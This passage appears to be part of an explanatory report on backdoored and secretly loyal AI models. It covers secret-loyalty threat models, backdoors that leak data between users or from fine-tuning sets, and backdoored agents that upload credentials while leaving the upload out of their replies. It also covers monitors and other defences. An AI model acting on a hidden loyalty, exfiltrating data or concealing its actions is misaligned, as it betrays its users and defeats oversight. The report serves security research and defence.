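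Kwon and colleagues classify these loyalties by the range of situations that activate them and the range of actions they can produce. A loyalty might affect the model only after a particular trigger, or the model might look for opportunities in every conversation. The model might take one action that the attacker chose in advance, or choose whatever would help the principal most. The table gives invented examples for a model that is secretly loyal to a software company.

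| When the loyalty activates | One action chosen in advance | Actions chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Only after a trigger | Adds a particular flaw to code when a certain phrase appears | Looks for ways to help the company after someone enters a password |
| In any situation | Always ranks the company's products first | Looks for ways to help the company during every task |

A model that takes one fixed action after a fixed trigger has an ordinary backdoor, which Banerjee and Aarne would not call a secret loyalty. The dispute over the seriousness of the threat mostly concerns models that would look for opportunities everywhere and choose their own actions.

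*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that someone who plants an ordinary backdoor decides in advance what the model will do and when, while someone who plants a broad loyalty specifies only a goal. The model then has to work out what the principal wants, recognise an opportunity, judge the risk of discovery and choose a suitable action. Defenders would have no fixed trigger to search for and no particular harmful output to expect.

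Kwon and colleagues also argue that secret loyalties need a different response from open ones. If a developer publishes a rule that its model should favour a certain party, customers can go elsewhere and governments can object. Neither can respond to a loyalty they don't know about, so the paper calls for technical ways to find it. Attackers also stand to gain more as models take on more responsibility. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* gives the examples of military targeting, work in national laboratories, and writing and checking software.

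The most serious scenario involves AI that develops other AI. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* argues that these attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. A model secretly loyal to an attacker could pass that loyalty on to a successor it helped build, so the attacker would not need to break in again.

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Banerjee sets out three conditions for catastrophic harm. An attacker must be able to train the intended loyalty, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must have enough ability and access to do serious damage. He thinks attackers can already train such loyalties or soon will be able to, and he expects models to have enough ability and access once they can automate AI research. He is least sure about concealment, because developers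 can monitor a model's reasoning and messages much more closely than anyone can monitor a human spy. He expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk "probably within a few years".

Kwon and colleagues cite Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as a warning. In July 2025, it consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The episode shows that a widely used model can give one person's opinions special weight without users being told, but it is weak evidence that deployed models have secret loyalties. If xAI's explanation is right, nobody planted the behaviour, so it doesn't meet the definition of a secret loyalty. Consulting Musk's opinions is also much less than working to advance his interests, and the behaviour was not hidden well enough to escape notice.

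### Could present models do this?

Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for a hidden party. Situational awareness is a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether it is in a test or in real use. Experiments so far are consistent with their view. Researchers have trained models to favour a principal under narrow conditions, and black-box audits struggled to tell these models from normal ones. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes whether anyone can build a broader version as an open question.

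This objection may not hold for long. Banerjee and Aarne themselves think models could soon gain the missing abilities. They cite experiments in which existing models concealed their intentions from developers, so models already have at least part of the necessary ability. They also consider sophisticated secret loyalties the most severe long-term threat of the kinds they examine.

People also disagree about how hard it would be to plant a broad loyalty. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that it would probably take much more poisoned data than a simple backdoor, because the model would have to learn a goal that carries over to unfamiliar situations. A commenter on the article responds that models have already learned who the likely principals are, what they want and how a secretly loyal person would behave, so an attacker would only have to connect this knowledge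 to a cue. As evidence, the commenter cites an experiment in which a small amount of fine-tuning made a model answer as Adolf Hitler, but only when the request had a certain format.

The article's author accepts that the knowledge is already there, but maintains that imitating a known character is far from pursuing someone's interests strategically. Training a model to pursue those interests would, in the author's view, still be harder than planting a simple backdoor. Neither side offers an experiment that settles the question.

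Another possible obstacle, according to Banerjee, is that training often has unintended effects. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code, and the models also endorsed violence and said that AI should enslave humans. Similarly, an attacker who tried to make a model loyal to one dictator might produce one that openly supported authoritarian governments in general, which people would soon notice. But he sees little evidence so far that this would stop an attacker, because the loyalties that researchers have planted in experiments behaved as intended.

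Defenders can narrow their search for a secret loyalty because it has to serve somebody, and only a limited number of people and organisations could plausibly arrange one. The trigger for an ordinary backdoor could be almost anything. Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, or between 500 and 2,000 lower-priority ones if the list includes everyone with inside access to the training systems of leading developers. Checking for each of them would still be slow, because a loyalty might appear only as a slight bias across many different situations, whereas a tester who guesses an ordinary backdoor's trigger can confirm it with a single prompt.

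## How can a backdoored model reveal other people's data and outputs?

A model can reveal only information that has reached it. A hosted model receives requests from many customers, often at the same moment, and a fine-tuned model may have memorised some of its owner's private training examples. Researchers have shown that a backdoor can expose either. (A backdoored agent can also send data out through its tools, as in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*.)

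Models without a backdoor also leak some data, so a fair experiment needs a clean model for comparison. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers can extract more training data from larger models, and that details repeated in the training data leak more easily.

### Why one request could affect another

A chip has to read the model's weights to produce each token of an answer. Reading them takes much of the time, so applying the weights to several requests at once takes little longer than applying them to one. The server therefore groups requests into a batch, gives each request its own row of a large array, runs the model on the whole array and returns each row of the result to whoever sent that request.

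Isolation means that each user's output depends only on that user's own input. If xᵢ is the input from user i and yᵢ is the output that user receives, then, leaving aside random draws,

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) for every user i

where f is the model. Most operations in a standard model work on each row separately, but nothing prevents a designer from adding one that combines rows.

### A backdoor that copies between users

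*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes an architectural backdoor that breaks the isolation between requests processed in the same batch. The attacker must be able to change the model's structure before a service starts using it, so they could be the model's supplier, an employee or the hosting company. They add a few operations to the model and change nothing else in the service. They then only need to send a request that contains the trigger and is processed in the same batch as a victim's request.

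Suppose a service batches requests from four people. Amira wants a contract summarised, Ben asks about a medical test result, Carla wants help with a letter to her landlord, and Dan, the attacker, sends a request containing the trigger. The server checks that all four have accounts, puts their requests in rows 1 to 4 and runs the model. The added operations detect the trigger in row 4 and replace Dan's output with a copy of Ben's from row 2. The server then correctly returns row 4 to Dan, but that row now contains Ben's answer. Ben receives his answer as usual and has no reason to suspect anything.

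The separation between rows failed inside the model, where there are no accounts or permissions to check, even though the login system, encrypted connections and routing all worked.

Dan could also copy in the other direction, so that Ben receives an answer Dan has chosen. Both reading and replacing are certain to work once the trigger activates, because the backdoor only moves numbers from one place in memory to another, so Küchler and colleagues did not measure a success rate for either.

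The third effect, steering, is less predictable. The backdoor pushes the model's internal representation of Ben's request in a chosen direction, for example towards refusing it. The team tested steering on three models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. When they steered at the best place in each model, it refused 100% of the requests, compared with between 0% and 29% before steering. Steering could also make the models tell users that they would be reported to a security team. It worked badly at some other places in the model, but an attacker can try them all in advance and keep the best.

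Dan cannot copy Ben's question directly, because the model has already processed everyone's prompts by the time the added operations detect the trigger. Only the outputs are available to copy, though the answer to a medical question may reveal most of the question. Steering can also get around this limit by making a model repeat the user's text before answering. At the best settings, the three models did this in 93% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 8% normally. The tests counted a success whenever the text appeared in the output, and did not measure a complete theft from one customer by another.

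An attacker also has little control over whose data they get, since the server decides which requests to batch together. Küchler and colleagues therefore think targeting a particular person would be difficult, but an attacker could eavesdrop on whoever shared a batch with them, or steer the answers other users receive as part of a phishing campaign. The researchers expect code reviews to deter employees of leading developers from planting such a backdoor. They are more worried about third parties who convert models to other formats or upload modified versions to public hubs.

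### Proving that a model keeps users apart

The same paper offers a remedy, a program that checks a model's structure before anyone uses it. The program numbers the users in a batch and follows their data through every operation. It labels each value with the lowest and highest user numbers that could have influenced it. A value that depends only on Ben, who is user 2, has the label (2, 2). When an operation combines two values, their labels combine as follows:

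(a, b) and (c, d) become (min(a, c), max(b, d))

If an operation mixes one of Ben's values, labelled (2, 2), with one of Dan's, labelled (4, 4), the result is labelled (2, 4). The two numbers differ, so more than one person has influenced the value. Later operations can only lower the first number or raise the second, so a mixed value can never regain a clean label. The model's weights come from no user, so they have a neutral label that leaves other labels unchanged.

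At the end, every value in row 1 should have the label (1, 1), every value in row 2 the label (2, 2), and so on. If they all do, the program has proved that no user's input can affect another user's result. This is much stronger evidence than testing the model with many inputs and seeing no leak, because a tester might never enter the trigger. Storing two numbers for each value, instead of a full list of users, keeps the work manageable. Checking even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes, and a provider doesn't need to repeat the check for every request.

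The proof applies only to the input sizes that the program examined, and an attacker could design a backdoor that activates at some other size, so a provider has to check every version that it deploys. The program cannot yet handle models whose structure changes as they run, does not cover leaks through timing, and assumes that the server and the compiler work correctly. An ordinary backdoor in the weights would pass, since it changes the answer to the request that contains the trigger but does not affect other people's answers.

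### Leaks that nobody planted

Küchler and colleagues ran the check on 1,680 model files from a Hugging Face community that publishes models in ONNX, a standard exchange format. It proved 361 files safe and found leaks in 269. The check reached no verdict on the other 1,050 because it needs, among other things, fixed array sizes and a rule for every operation in the model. The leaking files were 16% of the total but 43% of those with a verdict.

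These leaks were accidental. They came from dynamic quantisation, a common way to make models cheaper to run. Quantisation rounds numbers to a coarser scale. An 8-bit scale has 256 levels, and the dynamic version decides how far apart to space them while the model is running:

spacing = (largest value − smallest value) / 255

The problem arises when the software takes the largest and smallest values from the whole batch. Suppose Dan's values all lie between −1 and 1. Processed alone, they would have a spacing of 2/255, or about 0.008, and a value of 0.300 would become 0.298. If Ben's request adds a value of 5 to the batch, the spacing grows to 6/255, or about 0.024, and Dan's 0.300 becomes 0.306. Dan's output now depends slightly on Ben's request.

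Küchler and colleagues thought this would probably be hard to exploit. Less than a year later, a team that included one of them exploited it in the laboratory. In *Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), an attacker shared a batch with a victim and observed small changes in the probabilities of the attacker's own output. The attacker compared these with the changes that different guesses at the victim's tokens would cause, and recovered between 99.6% and 100% of the tokens.

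That figure comes from small-scale tests. The largest model had 135 million parameters, the batches contained only two requests, and the secret texts were at most 20 tokens long. The percentages also exclude attempts that ran past a four-hour limit. This removed 4 of 100 attempts for one general-purpose model and 12 of 100 for the other. For a tiny model trained on children's stories, it removed about 90 of 100 when the secret came from an encyclopedia or a news article.

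The output probabilities from a commercial service would be noisier. When the team sent one prompt to a hosted model 20 times, with random choice supposedly turned off, the probabilities still varied, which could hide the signal the attacker needs.

Software can easily remove this leak completely by calculating the spacing separately for each token, as many systems for running language models already do. But Foerster and colleagues found that vLLM, ONNX Runtime and PyTorch, three widely used frameworks, each had a mode that shared the spacing across the batch by default.

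Faults outside the model can also expose one user's data to another. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 bug in ChatGPT's caching system that showed some users the titles and histories of other users' chats. In an experiment in *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), one logged-in client of a model server restored another client's saved session data in all 200 attempts. The server checked that the client was allowed to connect, but not whether the data belonged to that client.

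The isolation check would miss both faults, because it examines only the model. Shi and colleagues instead enforce separation while the service is running. Their system encrypts each user's data with a different key and tracks who owns the data on the chip. This reduces the amount of work the service can handle by 4% to 10.7%.

### Tampered models that capture training data

A company may fine-tune an open-weight model on its own computers to keep its private data in-house. In 2024, two teams showed that this precaution can fail if someone has tampered with the model beforehand.

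In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) edited a model's weights to create what they call data traps. Each trap is a small part of the network that reacts to very few inputs. When a training example activates it, normal training writes that example into the trap's weights. The same update switches the trap off, so later examples can't overwrite the first. Anyone who obtains the finished weights can then read the example back.

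Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of training examples from image and text classifiers, including some nearly complete sentences. For the larger models, the attacker needed the final weights, which a company that offers only a hosted service would keep private. With black-box access, they could recover whole examples only from simple models. The backdoors also made the larger models somewhat less accurate.

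Differential privacy is the main mathematical defence against this kind of leak. A developer who uses it adds noise during training so that no single example can affect the finished model very much. The strength of the guarantee depends on a number called ε. Apart from a small allowance for failure, adding or removing one example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 3,000 at ε = 8. Developers have accepted guarantees this weak because real attacks seemed to reveal far less than the theory allows. With a backdoored model, however, Feng and Tramèr could tell whether one chosen example was in the training data almost as well as the guarantee permits.

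Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, focused on the question of whether a known record was in the data. The answer can itself be sensitive, for example if everyone in the dataset is a patient at the same clinic. Their attacker has a list of records and makes a language model memorise them before releasing it. If the victim's data contains one of the records, fine-tuning strengthens the model's memory of it. Otherwise the memory fades, and the attacker can detect the difference by querying the finished model.

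One test used records from a public dataset of personal details and allowed the attacker to wrongly identify 1% of the records absent from the fine-tuning data as present. Poisoning the model raised the share of present records that the attacker identified from 4.9% to 87.4%. Each of these records appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data, which made it easier to memorise. The attacker also needed the probabilities behind the model's output. When the service revealed only the five most likely tokens at each step, the rate for the poisoned model fell to 44.8%, still far above the 2.8% for a clean model.

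### Recovering a company's training questions

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, went further by using black-box access to recover whole examples from large language models. Their attacker is the provider of an open-weight model. A company downloads the model, fine-tunes it on private pairs of questions and answers, and offers the result as a public chatbot. The provider then uses the chatbot like any other customer, sends the trigger and receives the company's training questions.

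The provider can't know these questions when planting the backdoor. Most backdoors link a trigger to an output chosen in advance, but this one links it to the general skill of repeating training questions. When the company trains the model on new questions, the skill carries over to them. In the formula for a backdoored model, the target distribution pᵗ shifts to match the company's data. More than 99% of the private questions in the two main tests did not appear in the provider's training data, so the model must have learned them from the company's data.

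Zhang and colleagues focused on questions because an outsider can often regenerate the answers by asking another strong model. A well-chosen set of questions is harder to replace and may contain customers' personal details.

The experiments covered four models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and used 5,000 private examples each time. In the realistic setting, the provider did not know how the company's questions began and had to guess common opening words from public datasets. The provider recovered up to 76.3% of the questions word for word. The share rose to 94.9% for the largest model when the provider knew every opening word and how many questions began with each.

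Both results took many requests. The realistic test collected 2,000 responses for each opening word, so even 50 words could require 100,000. The 94.9% result required 200 responses for every private question, or about a million in total. A company that limited or monitored its customers' use might notice an attack on this scale, although the provider could spread the requests over many accounts. The responses also include invented questions, and the provider can't always tell which are real.

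The backdoor revealed much more than ordinary memorisation did. On one dataset of general questions, the provider recovered 9.1% of the questions from a 7-billion-parameter model without a backdoor and 39.6% with one. The team also scored how closely the best of ten responses matched a real question, starting from the first word. Across all four models and both main datasets, the scores ranged from 19% to 38% without a backdoor and from 38% to 82% with one. Larger models generally leaked more. The backdoor did not noticeably harm the models' general abilities, so a company that tested those abilities before use would have had no warning.

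### The training default behind the leak

During fine-tuning, software adjusts the model to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each token. The developer can calculate the loss on the answers alone or on both the questions and the answers. Several popular tools included both by default, including Hugging Face's TRL library, which the team used. Including the questions trains the model to write its users' questions as well as answer them, and the model memorises many of those questions.

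When Zhang and colleagues counted only the answers in the loss, the attack stopped working. The best-of-ten score fell from 63.5% to 14.3%, below the 27.4% for a model with no backdoor under the default setting. They present this mainly as an explanation of why the attack works, but it also looks like the most practical defence in the paper, since a developer only has to change how the software calculates the loss. They did not report whether the change makes the model less useful, and the model could still memorise private information in the answers.

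The other defences were less satisfactory:

- **Asking the model for its training questions.** This exposed a backdoor whose trigger was an ordinary instruction, because a similar instruction partly activated it. When the trigger was nonsense, the backdoored model leaked little more than a clean one.
- **Fine-tuning for longer.** The leak got worse with more passes through the data, because the model memorised the questions more thoroughly.
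- **Adding safety training.** A thousand examples of refusals made little difference. One model refused more of the provider's requests, but the provider could simply ask more often.
- **Using differential privacy.** This reduced the average match from about 51% to about 1%, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 14% to less than 5%.

Differential privacy worked here even at ε = 100, which is an extremely weak guarantee. This is consistent with Feng and Tramèr's near-limit result, which concerned detecting one chosen example. Copying thousands of complete questions requires the model to memorise far more, and a little noise can prevent that. However, differential privacy also removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

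### What researchers have tried since

The attack by Zhang and colleagues works on natural language, where some words are likely to follow others. A password or an access key is a random string, so an attacker has no natural opening to guess. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, planted artificial secrets in fine-tuning data and found that the earlier approach recovered none of them.

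Li and colleagues recovered more than 98% of secrets by tampering with the code that comes with a model instead of its weights. The code detects likely secrets during training and makes the model memorise them, and the attacker later retrieves them by querying the finished service. The attack requires the victim to run the attacker's code, but running custom code is common. Nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models that the team surveyed on Hugging Face required it. Differential privacy stopped the attack but removed more than half of the benefit of fine-tuning, and malicious code could turn the protection off anyway. The researchers advise developers not to trust such code by default and to remove credentials from their training data.

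A backdoor can also expose the data of organisations that train a model together. In federated learning, each participant trains on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server, which combines them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Efficiency to Leakage* that a malicious server can distribute a backdoored component that stores individual training examples in separate neurons. The server recovered 59% to 79% of participants' training samples, even when encryption let it see only the total of all participants' changes. *TriShield* (2026) proposes a defence that participants could add to their own training without the server's cooperation.

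A backdoor can expose an operator's instructions as well as its training data. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the length of the input triggers the model to reveal its system prompt. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after the model was trained further on an unrelated task. The model's accuracy on that task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a clean model, so the operator would not have noticed anything wrong.

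### What each attack requires and whom it harms

| Attack | What the attacker does beforehand | What the attacker needs later | Whose information leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying between users in a batch | Changes the structure of a model that a shared service will run | A place in the same batch as a victim | Other customers of the service |
| Recovering training questions | Publishes a backdoored model that a company fine-tunes | Black-box access and a very large number of responses | The company and anyone mentioned in its questions |
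| Reading data traps | Edits the weights of a model that a company fine-tunes | Usually the finished weights | The company and anyone in its training data |
| Checking for known records | Makes a model memorise records the attacker already has | Black-box access that includes probabilities | The people in those records |
| Stealing secrets through code | Publishes a model with malicious code | Black-box access | The owners of keys and other secrets in the training data |
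| Reconstructing data in federated learning | Controls the central server and supplies a tampered component | The combined changes from participants | The participating organisations and anyone in their data |

The batch attack harms people who did not choose the model and may not know which one the service uses. They cannot check the model themselves, so they depend on the provider. But the attacker can capture only what the service is processing while the attacker is connected. If someone runs the same model alone on their own computer, there are no other users' requests to steal.

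Fine-tuning attacks can succeed even if a company trains its model on a computer with no network connection, because the attacker doesn't need access to the fine-tuned model until the company opens it to the public. The company can reduce the risk by choosing a trustworthy base model and by leaving questions out of the training loss. Customers whose private messages may be in the training data can't take either precaution themselves.

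The attacks also differ in how easily a victim can recover. If a provider discovers a batch backdoor, it can replace the model and stop further leaks at once. If a company has fine-tuned a backdoored model, the model's weights store private data, so the company has to withdraw it and train again from a clean model. It can't recall copies of the weights it has already given away.

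## What can a backdoored model do when it runs as an agent?

A model by itself only produces text. When it runs as an agent, some of that text consists of tool calls, which are requests to use a tool, for example to open a file or send an email. The harness carries out each call and passes the result back to the model, which may then make another call or reply to the user. One task can take dozens of calls, and many users read only the reply.

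The harness acts with the authority of whoever deployed it. If an employee connects an agent to her mailbox, the mail server receives a valid login from her account. If a company runs the agent inside its network, the agent can reach databases that an outsider can't. A backdoored model can therefore use the deployer's identity, credentials and network access without having to steal a password or get past a firewall, and the logs may record its actions under the deployer's name.

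eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) warns that coding agents, which write and run software for a developer, may inherit the developer's full credentials. It describes a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, in which a clean-looking code repository exposed Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to prompt injection. That attack didn't need a backdoor in the model, but a backdoored model in the same position could use the same credentials.

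### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when someone tricks it into misusing its authority. The term comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy about a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder, which also held the billing records, because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

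Nobody had tampered with the compiler or stolen a password. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to the file, but not on whose behalf it was writing. Agents have the same problem. A harness can check that an agent has permission to send email, but that check doesn't show whether the user wanted a particular email or a hidden rule in the weights produced it.

Hardy's case is closer to prompt injection, because the compiler contained no hidden rule and the misleading instruction came from a user. With a backdoored agent, the deputy is more accurately the harness, which holds the permissions and carries out the model's calls without checking their purpose. Replacing the model would remove the backdoor, but the harness would still carry out the calls of the next compromised model.

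### Taking what an agent remembers

Many agents store details from earlier conversations so that users don't have to repeat themselves. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei) describes an attack on this memory called Back-Reveal. The attacker publishes a fine-tuned model as a specialist assistant for a particular group of people. Someone downloads it and connects it to a memory and a search tool. When a request contains the trigger, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker's server. It also answers the request, so the user sees nothing wrong.

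Zhang and Pei tested three models: a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, a Mistral model with 12 billion and OpenAI's gpt-oss with 20 billion. They tested each in three roles, as an assistant for livestreamers, for Alzheimer's caregivers and for students of AI. Each trigger consisted of one to five ordinary terms from the assistant's field. Across all configurations, the agent made the malicious calls on 94.3% to 98.8% of triggered requests, and triggers with more terms worked slightly better.

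With triggers like these, the victims activate the backdoor themselves by asking about their own work, so the attacker doesn't need to send the agent anything beforehand. The misfire rate was at most 0.3% for triggers of two or more words, but Zhang and Pei measured it on general-purpose requests, where specialist terms seldom come up. People who had downloaded an assistant for their own field would use those terms much more often, so a far larger share of their requests could leak data.

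The experiments ran in a sandbox with invented user profiles. Because the attacker's server can steer the agent towards asking for more personal details, Zhang and Pei also estimated how much an attacker could learn over a longer conversation. After five turns, the attacker would have about 7.8 of 10 profile details if the user always cooperated, but 2.6 if there were only a 50% chance at each turn that the user would stay engaged and the trigger would persist.

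These figures are much weaker evidence than the activation rates. Zhang and Pei calculated them from success rates for separate steps instead of running whole conversations, and they describe the 7.8 as an upper bound. Their published formula gives only about five or six details, even for a fully cooperative user.

### An action missing from the reply

Users often rely on an agent's reply to learn what it has done. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, showed that a backdoored agent can leave a malicious action out of that reply almost every time. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to carry out software tasks. The trigger was a particular year in the date that the harness supplies to the model. The agent worked normally until that year, when it made the tool call that the user's request required and added another that uploaded the user's credentials.

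The researchers trained six versions and tested each on 1,000 requests with the trigger and 1,000 without. The versions made the extra upload call on 99.6% to 99.9% of triggered requests and on no more than 0.6% of the others. In at least 95% of the cases where the backdoor activated, the upload appeared alongside the call the user wanted, so someone skimming the log would see the expected work.

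None of the poisoned models' replies in this test mentioned the upload. When the researchers showed the original model the same call and its result, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. The poisoned models had therefore learned to omit it. Pallakonda and colleagues had not rewarded them for concealment; the models had learned to imitate the replies in their training data, which never mentioned the upload.

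A date is an especially convenient trigger for an attacker because nobody has to send a message, and every copy of the model can start misbehaving at the same time. A company that tested the agent the year before, using the real date, would almost certainly miss the backdoor. It would probably be satisfied with the agent's performance, because the poisoned models chose the correct tool call on 88% to 90% of ordinary requests, compared with 57% to 60% for the original models. The smaller poisoned models scored about six points below the original across 18 standard tests, but a buyer could easily attribute this to the fine-tuning.

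Pallakonda and colleagues also trained the smaller model 161 times with different amounts of data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, however much clean data it used. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage. Near the threshold, the result depended largely on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random starting point had almost the same training loss, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

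SilentCall is easier to detect when it makes a malicious tool call than through ordinary tests. The researchers built a monitor that examines each tool call before the harness carries it out. A small, fast classifier screens every call and passes the most suspicious ones to a language model, which reads the conversation and checks whether the user's request justifies the call. In a test on 10,007 calls, the monitor caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. At that rate, an agent that made 200 legitimate calls a day would cause three or four false alarms a day. The monitor added about half a second per call on average.

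All the malicious calls in that test were the same upload in different conversations. The classifier had not seen this upload in training, which is encouraging, but we can't infer from the test how often the monitor would catch other malicious actions. Two other methods worked for people with access to the weights. One was to make the model's output much more random than usual, which caused it to make the hidden call on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests. The other was to compare the weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way. Standard safety and factuality tests could not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones. The study covers one family of models, one trigger and one malicious action.

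### From a malicious call to a completed theft

Back-Reveal and SilentCall both counted an attack as successful if the model made the malicious call, and SilentCall's upload had no real destination. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoored models in the coding harnesses Claude Code, Codex and Pi, explicitly distinguishes between making a call and the call working. Its "emit rate" includes calls that fail, because a model can respond to the trigger and still write a command that doesn't work. An activation rate of 99% therefore doesn't mean that 99% of attempts would end in theft.

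The security company ProjectDiscovery tested a backdoored Qwen model with 7 billion parameters in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. When the trigger appeared, the model had Codex run the attacker's command, which sent the project's credentials to a server that ProjectDiscovery had set up to collect them. Prince Chaddha describes the test in *How abliterated models can get you pwned* (October 2026).

"Abliterated" models are models altered to remove their refusals. They are popular downloads, and Chaddha thinks they are the main reason people install modified weights without checking them. But the backdoor does not depend on abliteration, since ProjectDiscovery planted it by fine-tuning an ordinary version of the model.

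The model made the malicious call on all 50 triggered prompts and the correct call on all 50 clean ones, but 50 clean prompts are too few to show that it would rarely misfire in daily use. The project cost less than $50. Its fine-tuning used 125 poisoned examples, whereas SilentCall never worked with fewer than 750, so neither number is a general minimum.

ProjectDiscovery's model contained the address of a file on the internet rather than the full set of harmful instructions, and the agent fetched and ran whatever was at that address. The person who controls the file can change what the agent does months after a company has installed it, without changing the model again. Even someone who fully understood the backdoor could not tell from the weights what it would eventually make the agent do.

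### Which permission causes the loss?

The agents in all three attacks could read private data and send it out, and their harnesses carried out their calls without independently checking whether the user wanted them. The evidence suggests that removing one of these conditions would help. Zhang and Pei say that strict limits on outgoing connections reduce exposure to Back-Reveal, and SilentCall's monitor added the missing check. But neither team removed the permissions one at a time to see when the theft became impossible.

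Suppose a small law firm installs an AI office assistant that runs on a backdoored model. Whenever a request mentions a particular client, the model tries to combine the assistant's permissions to send that client's files to someone outside the firm.

At first the assistant can only chat. The trigger may still activate the backdoor, but the model has no files to take and no way to send them. The firm then gives it access to the shared drive so it can answer questions about old cases. The model can now read the client's files, but it can put them only in its reply to the lawyer who asked. This does no harm if she is allowed to read them. If the assistant can open more files than she can, it may show her something confidential. This is Hardy's problem again, and it doesn't require a backdoor.

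Later, the firm lets the assistant send email to any address so that it can confirm appointments. The next time a lawyer asks about the client, the assistant answers her question and also emails the files to the outsider. The model's weights are the same as when it could only chat, but its hidden disposition now causes harm because it can send email.

Like email, a web search or any other tool that contacts an outside server can carry information out. The combination of permissions matters more than the order in which the firm grants them. If the firm had allowed email first and access to the files later, the second decision would have seemed just as reasonable and had the same result.

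The firm could still prevent the loss by requiring a person to approve each email to a new address. That person would have to look at the email itself, since the assistant's own account of its work might leave it out, as SilentCall's replies did. They would also have to keep looking. Pallakonda and colleagues describe how users may review every call at first, then switch to automatic approval once the agent has been right often enough. (Narrower permissions and sandboxes, which confine an agent to a restricted part of a computer, don't depend on anyone's patience in the same way.)

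### When the agent writes software

A coding agent can do harm without sending anything out. If it adds a flaw to a program and the developer accepts the change, everyone who installs the program will get the flaw, though most of them may never have used an AI agent. Disconnecting the agent from the internet would not prevent this, and deleting the model afterwards would not remove the flaw.

A researcher at AISLE built a harmless version of this attack. The researcher trained several models to repair security flaws in code, which they did correctly on ordinary projects. When the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they made the repair but also inserted one unnecessary line. The trigger was the project itself, which the models could recognise from its file names and coding style. The training also included other operating-system kernels so that the models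 would not react to those.

A developer could test such a model on every project except the targeted one and see only good repairs. The extra line in this demonstration was easy to recognise once someone looked for it. A real attacker would want a flaw that looked like an ordinary mistake, and the experiment did not test whether a model could write one that would pass a careful code review.

A backdoored coding agent can also damage the computer it works on. Minnich and colleagues warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints could allow remote code execution, in which an outsider runs commands on someone else's machine. This is often more serious than the theft of one file, because the commands can do anything the agent's account has permission to do. *Kerkoporta* includes an attack that sets up a channel for further commands, so the outsider may still have access after the agent finishes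 its task.

The agents that Hu and colleagues backdoored through pretraining data also ran an attacker's command. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that an agent did the same after a Microsoft team edited its neurons. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), agents based on frontier models can identify such edits in the weights. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique outside research.

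Attackers can also misuse coding tools without a backdoored model. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, the Miasma worm of June 2026 ran through such tools when a developer opened a contaminated folder.

The harm could last longer still if an agent builds its own tools. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly added a backdoor to a program it compiled and copied this behaviour into new versions of itself. The source code of both the program and the compiler would look clean. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) tests for a similar danger in coding agents that modify themselves. These agents attempt benchmark tasks, identify the capabilities they lack and write new tools to provide them. The researchers poisoned some of the tasks to encourage insecure code, then checked whether the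 weakness would pass into the tools.

Two of the weaknesses did so with both models tested, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-397B. One was an explicit backdoor, and the other disabled the check that a program is communicating with the right server. Most of the others did not. For instance, when the poisoned tasks encouraged code that would run untrusted input, gpt-oss-120b proposed a tool with a safeguard against it. In two other cases, the model often wrote the insecure code even on clean tasks, so an attacker would not have needed to poison anything.

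The researchers had modified the instructions that the agents used to diagnose their shortcomings, so the original system might be less susceptible. But the weaknesses that did pass through were in the agent's tools, not the model's weights. An owner who became suspicious and installed a clean model would still have the insecure tools, and the new model could use them to write more software.

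## Why do ordinary security controls miss a backdoor?

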